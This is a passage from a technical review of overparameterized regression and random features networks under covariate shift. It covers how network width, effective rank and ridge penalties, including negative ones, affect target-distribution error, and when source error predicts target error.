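In linear regression, each input feature has one coefficient, so p is both the input dimension and the number of parameters. In a neural network, adding hidden units increases the number of parameters but not the input dimension. The CIFAR-10 training set, for example, has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so the input dimension p is well below n for a network of any size. Mallinar and colleagues argue that deep learning usually works in this regime, with many parameters but few input dimensions relative to the number of training examples.

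A high input dimension doesn't guarantee a high effective rank R_k. If the source variances fall as 1/i² and k = 10, R_k never exceeds 32, even with infinitely many dimensions.

Extra input dimensions can even increase the error. In the earlier random features example with 100 input dimensions and 200 examples, the infinitely wide ReLU network had an error of 0.09 on the source and 0.28 on the target that has equal variance in every direction. With 800 input dimensions but the same mix of strong and weak directions and the same total signal, those errors rise to 0.50 and 0.81, because the new dimensions carry signal that the network can't learn from 200 examples.

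### Width in the random features model

The random features model separates width from input dimension, because N can grow while the data stay the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove three results about this:

- The bias never rises with N, whatever the ridge penalty, provided that ξ ≤ 1 (the linear part of each feature is no steeper on the target than on the source).
- With zero penalty and N > n, the variance never rises with N.
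- With zero penalty and N > n, the difference in error between a harder and an easier target never rises with N, provided that both have the same average variance as the source.

Matching the average variance also makes ξ equal to 1, so it satisfies the condition on the bias too.

The argument is short once the formula for an interpolating network is available. The missed shares q_i depend on the data and the nonlinearity, but beyond N = n they don't depend on the width. The bias is therefore constant there, and N appears in only one term of the variance:

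n/(N − n) · (σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S).

As N grows, the first factor falls while the others stay fixed. Only A_T, the average of λ̃_iq_i, differs between targets. It is larger for a harder target, which has relatively more variance in the directions where the network's error is largest. Increasing the width therefore reduces error more on the harder target, and the gap narrows.

When N is below n, adding units reduces the missed shares and therefore the bias. This reduction stops at N = n if the penalty is zero, but continues beyond it if the penalty is positive. The proof that the variance falls assumes zero penalty, but numerical results suggest that it also falls with a positive penalty.

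The table shows the formula's values for the case with 100 inputs, 200 examples and σ² = 0.1. The easier target has t = 2, and the harder target has equal variance in every direction.

| Hidden units | Easier target | No shift | Harder target | Harder target minus no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 4.08 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
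| Infinite | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit comes from increasing N beyond n, where the network has barely enough units to fit every label. For a wide network, n/(N − n) is close to n/N, the counterpart of n/R_k in the linear model. At infinite width, the remaining error comes from having only 200 noisy examples.

Whether this counts as robustness depends on the measure. The gap in the last column shrinks by a factor of almost eight, but the ratio of the harder target's error to the source error rises from 1.6 at 220 units to 3.2 at infinite width.

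Mismatched scales can reverse the effect of width on the bias. In the earlier example with h(u) = u·exp(−u²), where the network overestimates well-learned coefficients on the target, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that both the bias and the total error eventually rose with width at a fixed positive penalty, because a wider network learned those coefficients more fully. The rise disappeared when they chose the best penalty for the target, and it can't occur in an interpolating network, because the bias is constant beyond N = n.

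### Benign on the source, harmful on the target

In the proportional limit the source error never vanishes, so these results don't cover benign overfitting. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Hao, Lin, Zou and Zhang, studies a ReLU random features model whose source error vanishes. The input dimension is at least n⁴, and the width is at least p. The true function needn't be linear, but the network must be able to represent it almost exactly.

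A target input is a source-like input plus a random displacement with mean zero, which is independent of that input and of the label noise. The label follows the same function as before, evaluated at the displaced input. Let μ_i be the variance of the displacement along the i-th source eigenvector, and let η be a constant that sets the strength of the shift. A direction counts as major if λ_i exceeds tr(Σ_S)/(bn), where b is a constant. The allowed shifts satisfy three limits:

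- No μ_i exceeds η.
- Over the major directions, the ratios μ_i/λ_i add up to at most ηn. (The formal assumption omits the factor n, but the discussion and the upper bound both need it.)
- In the minor directions, no μ_i exceeds η times the largest minor source variance.

The theorem concerns the worst shift in this class. As n grows, the source excess risk goes to zero, while the target excess risk stays above a constant times

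σ²η · (p/N + share of the source variance in the minor directions).

The first term falls as the width N grows, and the second doesn't contain N. In both of Hao and colleagues' example variance sequences, the minor directions hold almost all the source variance, so the second term tends to σ²η. An upper bound has the same terms plus σ²η and a term for how steeply the true function varies, neither of which depends on width.

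A small displacement of the input changes the prediction by the displacement times the slope of the fitted function, so fitted noise affects robustness to the extent that it makes the function steeper. The slope that noise adds has two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in linear interpolation, and it persists at any width. The second comes from the random first layer. Each hidden unit contributes its own weight vector to the slope, and with finitely many units these vectors leave a remainder in a random direction. The squared length of this remainder is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units, so adding units shrinks it.

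The proof's approximations also give the size of the reduction. For a small displacement with equal variance in every direction, the random part contributes about 2.7·p/N times as much error as the part made of training inputs. Increasing the width from N = p to N = 2p removes about 37% of the added noise error, and letting it grow to infinity removes about 73%.

Averaging the predictions of several networks has the same effect as widening one. If K networks train on the same data but have independent random first layers, the random parts of their slopes point in unrelated directions, so averaging divides the squared length of the random part by K. The part made of training inputs is common to all the networks, so averaging doesn't change it. K networks of width N therefore reduce this kind of error about as well as one network of width KN. If the networks are already very wide, averaging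 gains almost nothing.

### How much the result depends on enormous shifts

The lower bound relies on a displacement with variance of about η·tr(Σ_S)/n in every minor direction. Over p directions, the variance adds up to about ηp/n times the total source variance. Since p is at least n⁴, this factor is at least ηn³, which is a million when n = 100 and η = 1. A displacement this large would be noticeable from the length of the inputs.

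Such a displacement also requires the largest minor source variance to be close to tr(Σ_S)/n. This holds when the variances decay smoothly, as in one of the paper's two examples, where they fall as i^(−5/6). The other example has one direction of variance 1 and n⁵ − 1 directions with variance of order n^(−21/5), far below tr(Σ_S)/n, which is of order n^(−1/5). Under the third limit, displacements in the minor directions must then be tiny, and by the proof's own approximations the target noise error vanishes. The lower bound therefore needs an extra condition on the source variances.

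The linear approximation is also weak, because a ReLU unit has a constant slope only until the displacement switches it on or off, and a displacement much larger than the original input switches about half the units. If the displacement has no more total variance than the source inputs, increasing the width could reduce the error by at most about 1.5σ²n/N, which is below 1.5σ²/n³ in this setting and therefore negligible.

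The exact random features formula nevertheless supports the width term's order of magnitude. For a ReLU, the term is proportional to the average variance of the target inputs, so a shift that multiplies this average by ηp/n changes the term from σ²n/N to σ²ηp/N. This extrapolates the formula beyond the fixed ratios for which Tripuraneni and colleagues proved it. Width matters here because the shift magnifies an error that was tiny on the source distribution.

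Hao and colleagues also ran simulations with 40 examples and 40 input dimensions, using a linear and a nonlinear true function. Wider networks and averages of two networks had lower target error, and averaging helped less as the width grew. But the label noise had a variance of only 0.000025, and with the linear function, the exact formula shows that the signal a network misses is thousands of times larger than that. The random first layer turns missed signal and label noise into variance in the same way. The simulations therefore confirm that width and averaging reduce the variance caused by the random first layer, but they barely test the theorem about fitted label noise.

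To show that real shifts can be large, the paper compares image features from a pretrained network across photographs, clip art, infographics, quick drawings and sketches. The most notable changes were among the largest variances. The data therefore support a limit that allows large shifts in the major directions more than they support the shift used for the lower bound, which acts on the minor directions.

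### Which size helps against which shift

Greater width reduces the error due to the random first layer, especially on target distributions that magnify this error. But greater width doesn't provide the high-dimensional inputs that make linear interpolation benign. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the effect of shift on fully connected networks depended on whether the input dimension p exceeded the sample size n, but not on hidden width.

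A higher effective rank protects against a proportional rise in the minor variances, because the harmless factor β can grow up to order R_k/n. But raising the rank by adding minor directions of the same variance also raises the implicit ridge penalty, which increases bias. In the running example with n = 100 and k = 5, suppose the number of minor directions rises from 10,000 to 40,000, each still with variance 0.001. The source noise error from these directions falls from 0.01σ² to 0.0025σ², so their target variances can be four times as large for the same error. The penalty rises from 10 to 40, so it shrinks the major coefficients by 29% instead of 9%, and the bias from the major directions grows tenfold even without a shift.

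Neither width nor effective rank protects against a large rise in the major variances, where only more data or less label noise helps.

More parameters also do not recover the signal that the interpolator missed in the minor directions. Widening an interpolating network leaves the missed share of that signal unchanged, and adding minor directions of the same variance raises s, which slightly increases the missed share.

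All these benefits require a shift unrelated to the fitted noise. Hao and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier study by Hao and Zhang of adversarial attacks, in which someone perturbs each input to maximize the model's error. Under these attacks, the error of a benignly overfitted model grew without limit as the sample size increased, and more overparameterization made the model more vulnerable.

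## Whether error on the source distribution predicts error on the target

People usually choose between models by testing them on held-out source data. This works for a shifted target only if models with lower source error also have lower target error, which is often true for real images. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for standard benchmarks, following the original procedure as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, according to Tripuraneni and colleagues, a classifier that gained 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on the original test set tended to gain 1.7 points on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong correlations for satellite images and wildlife photographs, across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for images of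 tissue.

The pattern has held up fairly well since then and extends to language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots models' losses on different datasets against each other and finds that the pretraining data determines the trend, while model size, architecture and optimisation settings have little effect. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that source loss predicts loss on unfamiliar text better than geometric measures of a model's internal representations do. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link as so reliable that it controls for source performance before testing whether success on one new dataset correlates with success on another.

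Source error does not always predict target error. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists the tissue images again as an exception, along with a question-answering dataset. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of spurious predictions for models trained on uncurated text embeddings of tabular data.

In the linear model with shared eigenvectors, the source and target excess risks, ∑ λ_i δ_i² and ∑ λ̃_i δ_i², are weighted sums of the same squared errors. One determines the other if the weights are proportional, or if the models being compared differ in only one respect, so that all their errors rise or fall together.

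### An exact line for random features

Network width is one such respect. In an interpolating random features network (N > n and no ridge penalty), width enters the error formula only through the factor n/(N − n). On the source this factor multiplies σ² + A_S, and on the target it multiplies (σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S). Here A_S and A_T average the missed share of each coefficient, weighted by the source and target variances. Eliminating the common factor gives

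target error = E_T + slope · (source error − E_S), with slope = (ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S),

where E_S and E_T are the errors at infinite width. Target error is therefore exactly linear in source error as the width varies, as Tripuraneni and colleagues proved. If source and target have the same average variance, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift, because A_T is then at least A_S, and at most 1 for an easy one.

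In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 200 examples, the slope is 1.52 for the harder target and 0.84 for the easier one. Tripuraneni and colleagues point to the same pattern in ImageNet classifiers, where the slope is above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images on which human annotators agreed.

However, the line depends on the training set size. With 400 examples instead of 200, the slope for the harder target falls to 1.38, because the network misses less of the signal in the weak directions. The theorem therefore explains why networks of different widths fall on a line, but not why models trained on different amounts of data also do, as Miller and colleagues found.

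Below N = n, target error is no longer a linear function of source error, because the missed shares depend on width. Extra units first recover signal in the strong directions, which carry 80% of the variance on the source but only 20% on the harder target. The formula gives an error of 1 on both distributions for a network with no units. With 20 units, the source error falls to 0.72 but the error on the harder target rises to 1.19, because the few random features also introduce errors along the weak directions. Between 20 and 60 units both errors fall, to 0.54 and 1.13, and as N approaches n both grow without limit. Real image classifiers also depart from a linear relation at low accuracy. Above N = n, the relation stays nearly linear with a small ridge penalty.

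### When lower source error guarantees lower target error

In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) ask when the relation between source and target error holds as the sample size, ridge penalty, loss function and label noise change together. They study linear models with Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the sample size n and the dimension p grow in proportion.

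In the simplest case, the source has variance 1 in some directions and 0 in the rest. In the directions where the source varies, the fitted coefficients behave like aθ, a scaled copy of the true coefficients θ, plus random noise of equal size in every direction. Training choices affect the fit only through a and the size of the noise. The source error is the missed signal, which is proportional to (1 − a)², plus the noise. In the target error, the missed signal is multiplied by γ, the target's average variance along the signal, and the noise is multiplied by κ, the target's average variance over all the directions in which the source varies.

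If γ = κ, the target error is γ times the source error plus a constant for signal in directions absent from the source distribution. If γ and κ differ, two models with the same source error can have different target errors, depending on how much of the source error is missed signal and how much is noise. For squared error, LeJeune and colleagues prove that source and target error have a monotone relation only if γ = κ.

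Classification is more forgiving. Multiplying all the coefficients by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a prediction, so only the ratio of noise to signal matters, and the relation is monotone even when γ and κ differ. If the target has no new directions, the misclassification rates R_S and R_T satisfy

tan(πR_T) = √(κ/γ) · tan(πR_S).

With κ/γ = 4, for example, when the source error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the target error rate falls from 18% to 10%. This curve is nearly straight on the transformed scale where Miller and colleagues found straight lines. The guarantee doesn't extend to the logistic and hinge losses commonly used to train classifiers. LeJeune and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models by their error rate on source data instead of their loss.

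The condition for squared error is much stricter when the source variances are unequal. LeJeune and colleagues' general theorem then requires the shift to multiply the total variance of each group of directions with equal source variance by the same factor. With one group of major directions and one of minor directions, this means α = β, which amounts to rescaling the inputs. Most of the shifts in the preceding sections do not meet this condition.

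Real networks show some of these limits. LeJeune and colleagues trained several networks to tell even from odd digits and tested them on digits from Swedish church records. The relationship between source and target accuracy differed by architecture, and accuracy on the church records tended to dip during training when source accuracy was around 90%. For object detectors, however, the squared error in the position of boxes drawn around people in one photograph collection was roughly a linear function of the error in another.

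### Two estimators that look alike on the source

The running example doesn't satisfy α = β when every target input variance is 1, and source error then predicts target error poorly. If someone knows the k major directions and runs least squares on those alone, the source variance is about σ²k/n, compared with σ²(k + 1)/n for the minimum-norm interpolator. The variance of least squares stays the same on the target, because its minor coefficients are zero and the input variances in the major directions haven't changed. The interpolator's variance rises to about σ²√n, as calculated earlier.

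| Variance, in units of σ² (k = 5) | Source, n = 100 | Target, n = 100 | Source, n = 10,000 | Target, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the major directions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.06 | 10 | 0.0006 | 100 |

A large enough source test set might detect the difference between 0.05σ² and 0.06σ², but it would not reveal the 200-fold difference on the target. Models can also have the same source variance and still differ widely on the target. Least squares fitted to only 83 of the 100 examples has the same source variance as the interpolator, 0.06σ², but its target variance is also 0.06σ², while the interpolator's is far higher.

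Even in this setting, target error can rise linearly with source error within a family of models. Multiplying the interpolator's minor coefficients by a number h between 0 and 1 gives a source variance of about σ²(k + h²)/n and a target variance of about σ²(k/n + h²√n). As h varies, these trace a line with slope n^1.5, which is 1,000 at n = 100. Fitting least squares to progressively fewer examples traces a line with slope 1. Both lines start from the same point, and source error alone isn't enough to tell which line a model is on. A strong correlation between source and target error among familiar models is therefore weak evidence about a new model that makes its errors in different directions.

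### How fitted label noise can reverse the relation

The slope is positive in all the linear examples above. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the slope can become negative when models fit noisy labels, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that predicts the sign of a score xᵀb. A few features determine the true label, and the rest are nuisance features, which play much the same part as minor directions. The shift adds a random vector to the nuisance features only. Three conditions on the fitted classifier make the shift harmful:

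- K nuisance features have nonzero weights, with sizes between w_min and w_max.
- On average, the shift lowers the score by at least g times the sum of the absolute values of these weights.
- No positively classified input has a score above g·w_min·K.

The average shift is then large enough to flip every positive prediction. Random variation in the shift partly cancels across features, so the probability that a positive prediction survives is at most

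exp(−K(g·w_min − C/K)² / (2v·w_max²)),

where C is the largest score and v bounds the variance of the shift in each feature. Noisy labels create the necessary weights because the signal features can't explain a wrong label, so the classifier has to use nuisance features to fit it.

Sanyal and colleagues state that minimum-norm interpolation of noisy labels makes the largest nuisance weight comparable to the overall length of the fitted noise. This is too strong when there are many Gaussian nuisance features, because the fitted noise then points in a random direction and every weight is small relative to that length. But many small weights can raise target error as much as one large weight. For a fixed overall length, spreading the weight over K features instead of one raises the sum of the absolute values by a factor of up to √K.

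In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. Without flipped labels, more data raised both. These results depend heavily on the design of the shift. For each fitted classifier, they moved the nuisance features by 0.25 on average in the direction opposite to that classifier's weights. They therefore tested each classifier on a different target distribution, chosen after training to exploit the noise it had fitted.

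When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the correlation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45 degrees and became more positive as the angle approached 90. In 299 dimensions, a direction chosen independently of the training sample is usually within a few degrees of 90 from the worst direction. The simulation is therefore better evidence about adversarial shifts than about ordinary covariate shift.

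The experiments on images use targets that don't depend on the fitted model. In one, networks learned to tell whether a digit was below 5. The digit's colour partly predicted the label in the training images, but was much less reliable in the target images. Source and target accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but moved in opposite directions when there was a lot.

In the other experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 models on satellite images in which geographic region was a misleading cue to the label. Source and target accuracy were positively correlated among models that fitted clean labels exactly, and negatively correlated among models that fitted noisy labels exactly. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller width prevented an exact fit to the noisy labels, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels. When they removed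 the regional cue and kept the noise, the correlation was almost zero. Fitting noise alone therefore made source accuracy uninformative, and the correlation turned negative only when there was also a misleading cue. Because the link between cue and label changes in both experiments, neither is a pure covariate shift.

### What unlabelled target inputs reveal

Unlabeled target inputs contain information about the target variances λ̃_i, but source data do not. In the running example, the lengths of the target inputs would be enough to reveal the shift. Given estimates of the target variances and σ², the formula for fitted noise predicts the interpolator's target variance, which is 10σ² at n = 100.

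Comparing the two estimators' predictions on target inputs gives a similar warning without a formula. The predictions differ by about 10σ² in mean square. This difference can't exceed twice the sum of the two estimators' excess risks on the target, so at least one of those risks is 2.5σ² or more.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* builds on the observation that when classifiers' accuracies on source and target lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of classifiers agree tend to lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can use the agreement line to estimate target accuracy.

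However, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that in random features regression the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts. The width formula shows why. Two infinitely wide networks trained on the same data make identical predictions, so they never disagree on either distribution. Yet in the example above, both have an error of 0.28 on the harder target. Disagreement between narrower interpolating networks reveals the slope of 1.52 but not the error that remains at infinite width.

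Unlabelled inputs also can't reveal signal that the source data barely showed. In the earlier example where the target adds variance 1 along one minor direction j, the target inputs are the same whether θ_j is 0 or 1, so distinguishing the two cases requires target labels or outside knowledge of θ_j.

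## How much ridge penalty is best when the test distribution differs

A ridge penalty chosen on held-out source data may shrink the coefficients too much or too little for a different distribution, where the best penalty is sometimes negative. A penalty of zero gives the interpolator, so finding the best penalty also shows whether fitting the labels exactly was a good choice.

### The target error for any penalty

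*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, by Pratik Patil, Jin-Hong Du and Ryan Tibshirani, gives the target error of ridge regression in the limit where n and p grow with their ratio φ = p/n fixed. Write the sum of the explicit penalty τ and the implicit one as nμ. It solves

nμ = τ + ∑ λ_iq_i, where q_i = μ/(μ + λ_i)

is the share of the i-th coefficient that the model misses. If u has entries q_iθ_i, then

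target excess risk = uᵀΣ_Tu + γ_T/(1 − γ_S) · (σ² + uᵀΣ_Su).

Here γ_T = (1/n) ∑ λ̃_iλ_i/(λ_i + μ)², and γ_S is the same expression with λ_i in place of λ̃_i. As before, the first term is missed signal and the second is variance.

This is the formula Canatar and colleagues derived for kernels, with the source excess risk written out. Patil and colleagues prove it for linear regression without assuming Gaussian inputs and extend it to negative penalties.

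### What a negative penalty does

The ridge solution Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y is still well defined when τ is slightly below zero. Along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix XXᵀ with eigenvalue g, the component of the fitted training values is g/(g + τ) times that of the labels. The model therefore undershoots the labels when τ is positive, interpolates them when τ is zero, and overshoots them when τ is negative. A negative penalty makes the coefficients larger than the interpolator's, which offsets some of the implicit shrinkage but also amplifies the noise.

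With p > n, the usual objective ‖y − Xb‖² + τ‖b‖² has no minimum when τ is negative, because b can grow without limit in directions perpendicular to every training input. The ridge formula gives the minimum when b is restricted to linear combinations of the training inputs, as long as τ is above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. As τ approaches that limit, g + τ approaches zero for one eigenvector, and the noise along it grows without bound. In the error formula, γ_S reaches 1 at this limit.

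If the source has variance 1 in every direction, the lower limit on the penalty is −n(√φ − 1)², or about −0.17n when p = 2n. For other sources, earlier papers multiplied this expression by the smallest source variance, which gives a simple bound that is safe but can be too strict. With 20 directions of variance 4, 80 of variance 0.25 and 25 examples, the simple bound is −6.25, while the exact limit is about −9.7. Patil and colleagues plot a case where the best penalty is more negative than the simple bound, so the difference can matter in practice.

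### When the target makes no difference

Suppose that the true coefficients are random and isotropic: uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance α²/p each. Fix the training inputs and take an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue g > 0. The average squared error of the fitted coefficients along it is

(τ²α²/p + gσ²)/(g + τ)².

The first part of the numerator comes from missed signal and the second from noise. The derivative with respect to τ has the same sign as τα²/p − σ², whatever the value of g. Every direction therefore has its lowest error at the same penalty,

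τ = pσ²/α².

Errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated on average, so the target distribution only determines how much weight each error gets. The same penalty minimizes the error along every eigenvector, so it remains the best choice when the weights change. Cross-validation on source data, which estimates the source error for each penalty, therefore also finds the best penalty for any target. The argument holds for finite samples and allows negative penalties.

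Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a matching result for random features networks of infinite width, when source and target have the same average input variance. The nonlinearity already acts as a penalty of pω, and an explicit penalty changes ω to ω + τ/ρ. The best total is σ², so the best explicit penalty is

τ = ρ(σ² − ω).

The best penalty is negative whenever the noise variance is below ω. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, 200 examples and σ² = 0.1, it is −0.07. This reduces the error from 0.09 to 0.07 without a shift, from 0.28 to 0.20 on the target with equal variance in every direction, and from 0.03 to 0.02 on the easier target. The tuned error is A_T, the average of λ̃_iq_i, so a harder shift raises it at every noise level.

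At finite width, the best penalty does depend on the target. The random first layer makes some linear functions easier to represent than others, so the ridge penalty no longer matches isotropic coefficients. Tripuraneni and colleagues computed the best non-negative penalties for ReLU networks with n = 2p and σ² = 1. When they tuned the penalty on the target, the target error never rose with width, and the usual peak at N = n disappeared. When they tuned it on the source, the target error still peaked under hard shifts, but at a different width.

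The best penalties for the source and shifted distributions differed most when the network had fewer hidden units (N) than examples (n). In that range, the best penalty was much larger for hard shifts than for the source. The two penalties were similar when N was greater than n, and they seemed to coincide at about N = 2n for every shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues could not explain why they coincided there.

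### Fixed coefficients and the sign of the best penalty

Benign overfitting needs signal concentrated in the major directions, so the isotropic result doesn't cover it. For fixed coefficients, Patil and colleagues prove three results about covariate shift:

- With p < n, the best penalty is never negative, whatever the target.
- With p > n and a target that has equal variance in every direction, it is never negative either.
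- With p > n and a source that has equal variance in every direction, it can be negative.

The first result holds because least squares has no bias, so a negative penalty can only add bias, and the penalty also increases the variance. On an isotropic target, the squared errors along different eigenvectors add up, and a negative penalty increases each of them, but on other targets errors can offset each other. An interpolator recovers the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs and misses the rest. If the two parts contribute to target labels in the same direction, exaggerating the first can compensate for missing the second.

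The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the source has variance 1 in every direction. All the missed shares then equal a single number q, and the error formula reduces to

target excess risk = t · source excess risk + (θᵀΣ_Tθ − t‖θ‖²)q²,

where t is the average target variance. A larger penalty raises q. If the target varies more along θ than along an average direction, the bracket is positive, and the best penalty for the target is smaller than the best penalty for the source. If it varies less along θ, the best penalty is larger. When the bracket is zero, target error is proportional to source error, and tuning on the source is safe. This is the same condition that LeJeune and colleagues found for a monotone relation between the two errors.

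The best penalty for this source is pσ²/‖θ‖², which is positive, so the bracket has to be large enough to push the best target penalty below zero. Comparing the slopes of the two terms at τ = 0 gives the condition

θᵀΣ_Tθ > t(‖θ‖² + (φ/(φ − 1))³σ²).

When it holds, interpolation already shrinks the coefficients too much. (The published inequality divides θᵀΣ_Tθ and ‖θ‖² by p but leaves the noise term as it is. The version here follows from the error formula.)

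Patil and colleagues illustrate the result with φ = 1.5, σ² = 0.01, ‖θ‖² = 0.5, t = 1 and θᵀΣ_Tθ = 0.83. The right-hand side is 0.5 + 27 · 0.01 = 0.77, so the best penalty is negative. It is about −0.004n and reduces the target excess risk only from 0.2237 to 0.2236. Tuning on the source gives a penalty of 0.03n and a target excess risk of 0.229, which is 2% above the minimum.

The choice matters when the target varies much more along θ than in other directions. Let φ = 2, σ² = 0.01 and ‖θ‖² = 1, and let the target have variance 10 along θ and 1 in every other direction.

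| Penalty | Share of each coefficient missed | Source excess risk | Target excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02n, best for the source | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.85 |
| 0, interpolation | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2.76 |
| −0.16n, best for the target | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.93 |

The negative penalty reduces the target error by 30% but raises the source error by 45%, so anyone tuning on source data would reject it. It is also close to the limit of −0.17n. Because the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ varies from sample to sample, a penalty this close to the limit could amplify the noise far more than the formula predicts when there are only a few hundred examples.

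With fewer dimensions than examples, a negative penalty can help only under regression shift. If the target's true coefficients are θ + g, the excess risk gains the terms 2uᵀΣ_Tg + gᵀΣ_Tg. The first term is negative when the fit overshoots θ in the direction of g. Patil and colleagues give an example with φ = 0.5 in which the target coefficients are twice the source coefficients. In a simpler version, with variance 1 in every direction, ‖θ‖² = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01, the best negative penalty reduces the target excess risk from 0.51 to 0.40. The gain has little to do with overfitting. Least squares estimates the source coefficients accurately, but they are too small for the target, and the negative penalty corrects some of the difference by enlarging the estimates.

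### The best penalty in the running example

The best penalty can be negative even without a shift. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu show that this happens without label noise if the signal is consistently stronger in directions with more input variance. Patil and colleagues give a weaker condition that also allows for noise. In one of their examples, the signal is split equally between the directions with the largest and smallest variance, and the best penalty is still negative when the noise variance σ² is 0.01, but not when it is 1.

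The running example, with all its signal in the major directions, lies outside their assumptions because its minor variances shrink to zero. The approximations from the linear model still give a simple answer. The total penalty s + τ removes major signal worth about (s + τ)²‖θ‖²/n² on the source, and the noise in the minor coefficients adds about σ²/(s + τ)². If the target multiplies the major variances by α and the minor ones by β, it multiplies the two terms by the same factors. Their sum is smallest when

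s + τ = √n · (βσ²/(α‖θ‖²))^(1/4).

The interpolator's total penalty is s = √n, so it is the best ridge model only if β/α = ‖θ‖²/σ². With ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this requires the target's minor variances to have grown tenfold relative to its major ones. On the source, the best ridge penalty is −0.44√n, or about −4.4 at n = 100, which reduces the sum of the two terms from 0.011 to about 0.006. A moderate shift into the minor directions therefore raises the interpolator's error but brings it closer to the lowest error any ridge penalty can achieve.

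The fourth root means that the best total penalty changes slowly. A 100-fold rise in β/α only roughly triples it. Keeping the penalty tuned on the source can still be costly, because it multiplies the sum of the two terms by

(√(β/α) + √(α/β))/2

relative to its minimum. This factor is 1.7 when β/α = 10 and 5 when β/α = 100. It leaves out the noise in the major coefficients, which barely depends on the penalty.

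Tuning on the target doesn't remove ridge regression's disadvantage against principal component regression when the target varies strongly in the minor directions.

### More data and a well-tuned penalty

An untuned model can get worse with more data. The interpolator's error peaks when n is close to p, so adding examples to a model with p > n at first raises the error. A fixed positive penalty doesn't always prevent this. Patil and colleagues show that when the source has equal variance in every direction, there is no shift, and τ/n is held fixed, the bias grows with the sample size as long as p/n is above 1 + τ/n. The total error also grows if there is little label noise.

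The monotonicity theorem shows that the lowest target error over all allowed penalties never rises as p/n falls. This holds under any combination of covariate shift and regression shift.

This follows from the error formula. If n increases while μ and the number of dimensions stay fixed, the missed shares q_i don't change, and neither do the terms for missed signal and regression shift. The variance falls because the sums γ_T and γ_S have a factor of 1/n. Some value of τ always gives the old μ with the larger sample, and the best τ does at least as well as that one. The same reasoning applies when penalties must be non-negative, because keeping μ fixed as n grows requires a larger τ.

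The published proof instead uses averages of models fitted to random subsets of the data. Averaging over all subsets of a given size has the same effect on the error as raising the ridge penalty. Averaging interpolators fitted to subsets can therefore match the error of ridge regression with a positive penalty but not a negative one, so no subset size can match the best penalty when it is negative.

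The theorem assumes that the penalty μ minimizes target error. It gives no guarantee for a μ tuned on source data, which may move away from the best value for the target as the sample grows.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues tested the effect of a shift on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They converted each image into 1,000 random cosine and sine features and used ridge regression to predict the digit as a number from 0 to 9. They trained each model on 64 images and averaged the results over 100 such training sets. To create a shift, they removed some digits from the 10,000 test images but not from the training images.

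| Digits missing from the target | None | 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best penalty for the target | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.48 | 1.44 |

The best penalty fell as the middle digits were removed from the test data, then became positive again when the ones were removed too. Patil and colleagues attribute the reversal to a weaker alignment between signal and target inputs. A simple calculation also fits the direction of both changes. Ridge regression pulls predictions towards the training average of about 4.5, which adds little error for a 3 or a 4 but a lot for a 0 or a 9. If all digits are equally common, their average squared distance from 4.5 is 8.25. Removing 2, 3 and 4 raises it to 10.5, so strong shrinkage adds more error, and removing 1 as well lowers it to 10.25. This last drop is small, and it doesn't explain why the last penalty in the table is the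 largest.

The experiment is weak evidence about covariate shift in the linear model. Removing the fours hardly changes the relation between image and digit, but that relation isn't linear in the features, so the best linear predictor for the remaining digits differs from the one for all ten. In the theory's terms, this is a regression shift combined with a covariate shift. The models also predicted poorly, with mean squared errors of roughly 8 to 10, whereas always guessing 4.5 would give about 8.25 on the full set of digits.

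### Choosing a penalty without target labels

Since unlabelled target inputs reveal γ_T but not the missed signal, choosing a penalty for the target also requires some estimate of the coefficients.

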